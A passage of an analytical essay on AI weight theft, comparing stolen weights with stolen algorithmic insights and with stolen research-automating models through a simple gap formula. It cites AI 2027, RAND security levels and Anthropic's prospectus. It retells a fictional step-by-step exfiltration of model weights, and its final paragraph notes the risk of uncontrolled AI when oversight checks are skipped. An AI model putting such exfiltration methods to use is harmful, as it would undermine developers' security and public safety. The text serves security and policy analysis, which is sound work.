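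The experiments and products so far suggest very different values of *r* for different outsiders. For a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and shares the result, *r* is close to zero. Cursor kept pace with the frontier for a time with a model built on Kimi K2.5, but only in programming, and only by using several times as much computation as went into training the base model. An outsider with that much computation could perhaps pretrain its own model.

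Distillation complicates the comparison because it makes *r* depend on *g*. If outsiders recover half of every improvement this way, *r* is 7 when *g* is 14, and *r* rises to 14 if the developer doubles its pace to 28. The gap still grows, but outsiders keep improving at half the developer's pace however fast it works.

A developer that slows down for safety reasons lowers *g*, and people with a stolen copy have no obligation to slow down too. This is a problem for any agreement to pace AI development. Zvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. An industry-wide agreement to slow down would protect the public better if the companies also kept their existing weights secure, since people with a stolen copy could catch up during the slowdown.

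### The theft of Agent-2

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagined how China might steal the best model of a leading American company. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered the part after 2026 much less certain than the earlier part, and thought events could plausibly move about five times faster or slower.

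In mid-2026, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal Agent-1 now, which speeds up OpenBrain's research on algorithms by about 50%, or wait for a better model and risk losing their chance. This is the waiting problem from the AACS game, except that the attacker may lose access at any time.

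They wait. In February 2027 they take Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms and which the company has not released. The theft goes as follows:

1. An insider's administrator account gives the attackers control of about 25 servers that run the model.
2. They extract the encryption keys from the servers and wait for a routine update, when the weights pass through.
3. Each server sends out about 4% of the model, or roughly 100 GB, at less than 1 GB a second. Splitting up the transfer avoids a large jump in network traffic.
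4. The pieces travel to China by separate routes, and the attackers decrypt them there. Getting everything out of the data centre takes less than two hours.

A monitoring system detects the transfer, so the American government learns of the theft almost immediately. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and attacks DeepCent's computers, with little success.

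In *AI 2027*, the stolen weights give DeepCent a better research assistant than it could have built itself, which it then trains further. By August 2027 it is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. But it still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. Its models speed up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's newer ones. In the gap formula, the theft moves DeepCent's starting point forward and raises *r*, but *g* rises faster.

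The story has only one theft of weights. In a later discussion, the writers called this choice a toss-up and said China might well have stolen a later model too. They left out a second theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make it slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind, so a newer copy was not worth the much greater effort.

Much of the added difficulty comes from limits on how fast data can leave the data centres. The next model, Agent-3, takes up about 10 terabytes at full precision, and OpenBrain closes enough of its fast connections that copying it would take more than three months, at about 1.3 megabytes a second. At that speed, a copy rounded from 16 bits per weight to 4 would take about three weeks.

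A commenter on the scenario later became less optimistic about upload limits, largely for this reason. Developers were training smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might be able to compress the files further than he had expected. He now guessed that China would have stolen the later post-training, and probably a full set of weights as well, though a single theft was still plausible. If he is right, the snapshot argument fails at an early step, because the thief gets an update.

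*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes how OpenBrain's security changes, using a scale from 1 to 5 adapted from RAND. A company at level 3 can resist criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and one at level 5 can resist a state that spends up to $1 billion and assigns about 1,000 people. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of preventing that level's attackers from stealing its weights within two months.

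This definition allows a rough estimate of *C*. An attacker who has a 5% chance of success and tries every two months would succeed after 40 months on average. If *L* is six months, a developer facing only that attacker would keep 87% of its exclusive value. But the estimate applies only to attackers the developer is ready for. A developer at level 3 has no such assurance against a state. Dean thought the leading American AI start-ups were at level 2 in late 2024.

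In the scenario, the American government and OpenBrain take about a year to get from level 3 to level 5, even though the theft gives them a reason to hurry. So *C* is short before the theft and lengthens afterwards. A developer's successor models would be least protected in the first few months after a leak, which is also when the developer most needs them.

### Weights or algorithmic insights

A thief could also try to steal the developer's methods. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may be a new network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes reinforcement learning more stable.

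They argue that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model. A thief can use stolen weights at once but has only that model, while a thief with a stolen training method can apply it to every model they build. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A rival that had obtained this method before its publication would have got no working model from it, but could have improved all its later ones.

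Every eight months, better algorithms have roughly halved the computation needed for a given level of performance, an almost threefold saving each year. A laboratory that obtained a year's worth of a rival's insights could therefore gain about as much as it would from tripling its computing power.

Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point, since he thinks stolen weights have little value to most thieves. A state that sold access to a stolen model could not match the original developer's prices, because it would lack the chips and the scale. It might sell the files to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more, but he doubts that many would pay so much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. He expects researchers to learn little from the weights beyond the model's architecture.

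Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, so the weights and the innovations are not completely separate assets. They differ from Banerjee mainly in how much value they see in an immediately usable model. They stress that its holder can run it and fine-tune it without any research, whereas an insight is useless to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. In *AI 2027*, Russia regularly steals American secrets but can do little with them because it has no comparable AI project.

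Whether a thief would rather have the weights or the insights therefore depends on who the thief is. Criminals would much rather have the weights, while a large AI company might prefer the insights, especially if its own models are only a few months behind. In the gap formula, weights give outsiders a better starting point, and insights raise *r* for as long as they stay useful. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers or surpasses them, while others last for years.

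Insights are also much harder to guard. Weights are a large file on a few well-protected servers, but someone can pass on an important idea in a conversation at a party. Dean estimates that a thief would need about 1 kilobyte a month to keep up with a company's most useful recent secrets, compared with 2 terabytes for a model. He calls this a factor of about a million, but his figures give about two billion. He also estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading company know enough to repeat important secrets from memory.

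A developer can secure its weights with less trouble than its insights, and it gets more certainty in return. Protecting insights against a powerful state could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such measures to interfere with research more than protecting weights does. A company that took them too far could lower its own *g* by more than it lowered its rivals' *r*.

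The worst outcome for the developer is to lose both the weights and its training methods, because a rival with both could continue the model's development roughly where the developer left off. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies read OpenBrain's secrets for years before they steal Agent-2's weights.

### A stolen model that does AI research

The distinction between weights and insights weakens if the model can produce insights itself. Banerjee notes this exception, which is the hardest case for the snapshot argument because a copy that speeds up AI research raises *r*.

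In *AI 2027*, the speed-up is a multiplier on algorithmic research. With a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it otherwise would in three. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which a model cannot speed up in the same way. Tripling algorithmic progress therefore only doubles overall progress.

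Suppose that, without help from AI, a developer would improve by 14 points a year and a rival laboratory by 10. The developer then trains a model that doubles its overall progress, and the rival steals it. For simplicity, assume the rival has enough chips to get the same benefit.

| Situation | Developer's rate | Rival's rate | Gap grows each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the research model | 14 | 10 | 4 |
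| Only the developer has it | 28 | 10 | 18 |
| Both have it after the theft | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| The developer moves on to a model that triples progress | 42 | 20 | 22 |

The theft removes more than half of the developer's growing lead, but the developer still pulls ahead. Giving both sides the same multiplier doesn't help the slower one catch up. To catch up, the rival also needs something else, such as more computing power, the developer's secrets, or a pause by the developer.

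This calculation is less reassuring for the public, because the rival now improves twice as fast and so reaches any given level of dangerous ability in half the time, whether or not the developer is further ahead. A government worried about what a hostile state could do with AI would care more about this speed than about the size of the lead.

How likely this case is depends on how close current models are to doing such research, and the evidence from 2026 comes mostly from the companies themselves. US law requires a company to file a prospectus, called an S-1, before it can sell shares to the public. As Zvi reads Anthropic's S-1, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Anthropic wrote in an amended version that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI,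 according to Zvi, who called the sentence highly scary.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the warning concerns future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model crosses the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly and might miss the next one.

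Anthropic has both legal and commercial reasons to make this statement. A prospectus has to warn investors of risks, and lawyers prefer to list too many. A company selling shares also benefits if investors believe that its models will soon speed up its own research. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the acceleration will be.

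Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that a thief could make full use of such a model. Research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, but assumes that this only quadruples its rate of algorithmic progress. By mid-2027 in the story, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run its AI researchers and 25% for their experiments. A thief with few chips could run some of the researchers but could not test most of their ideas.

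Companies have been buying computing power on a scale that no criminal group with a stolen research model could match, and that even a large state would struggle to match. Zvi puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. One set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That would rent about 1.4 million chips at $3 per chip per hour.

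Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computation or less in training. But DeepSeek still had substantial resources. Its published training cost left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

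A stolen research model would therefore be most useful to a state or company that already has a strong AI programme and many chips, and wants to move faster. The thief might also use the model less cautiously than its developer. According to UA.News, Anthropic does not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control. Checking the model's work takes time, so a thief who skipped the checks could get more research per chip from the same weights than the developer, but would risk building something that nobody controls.
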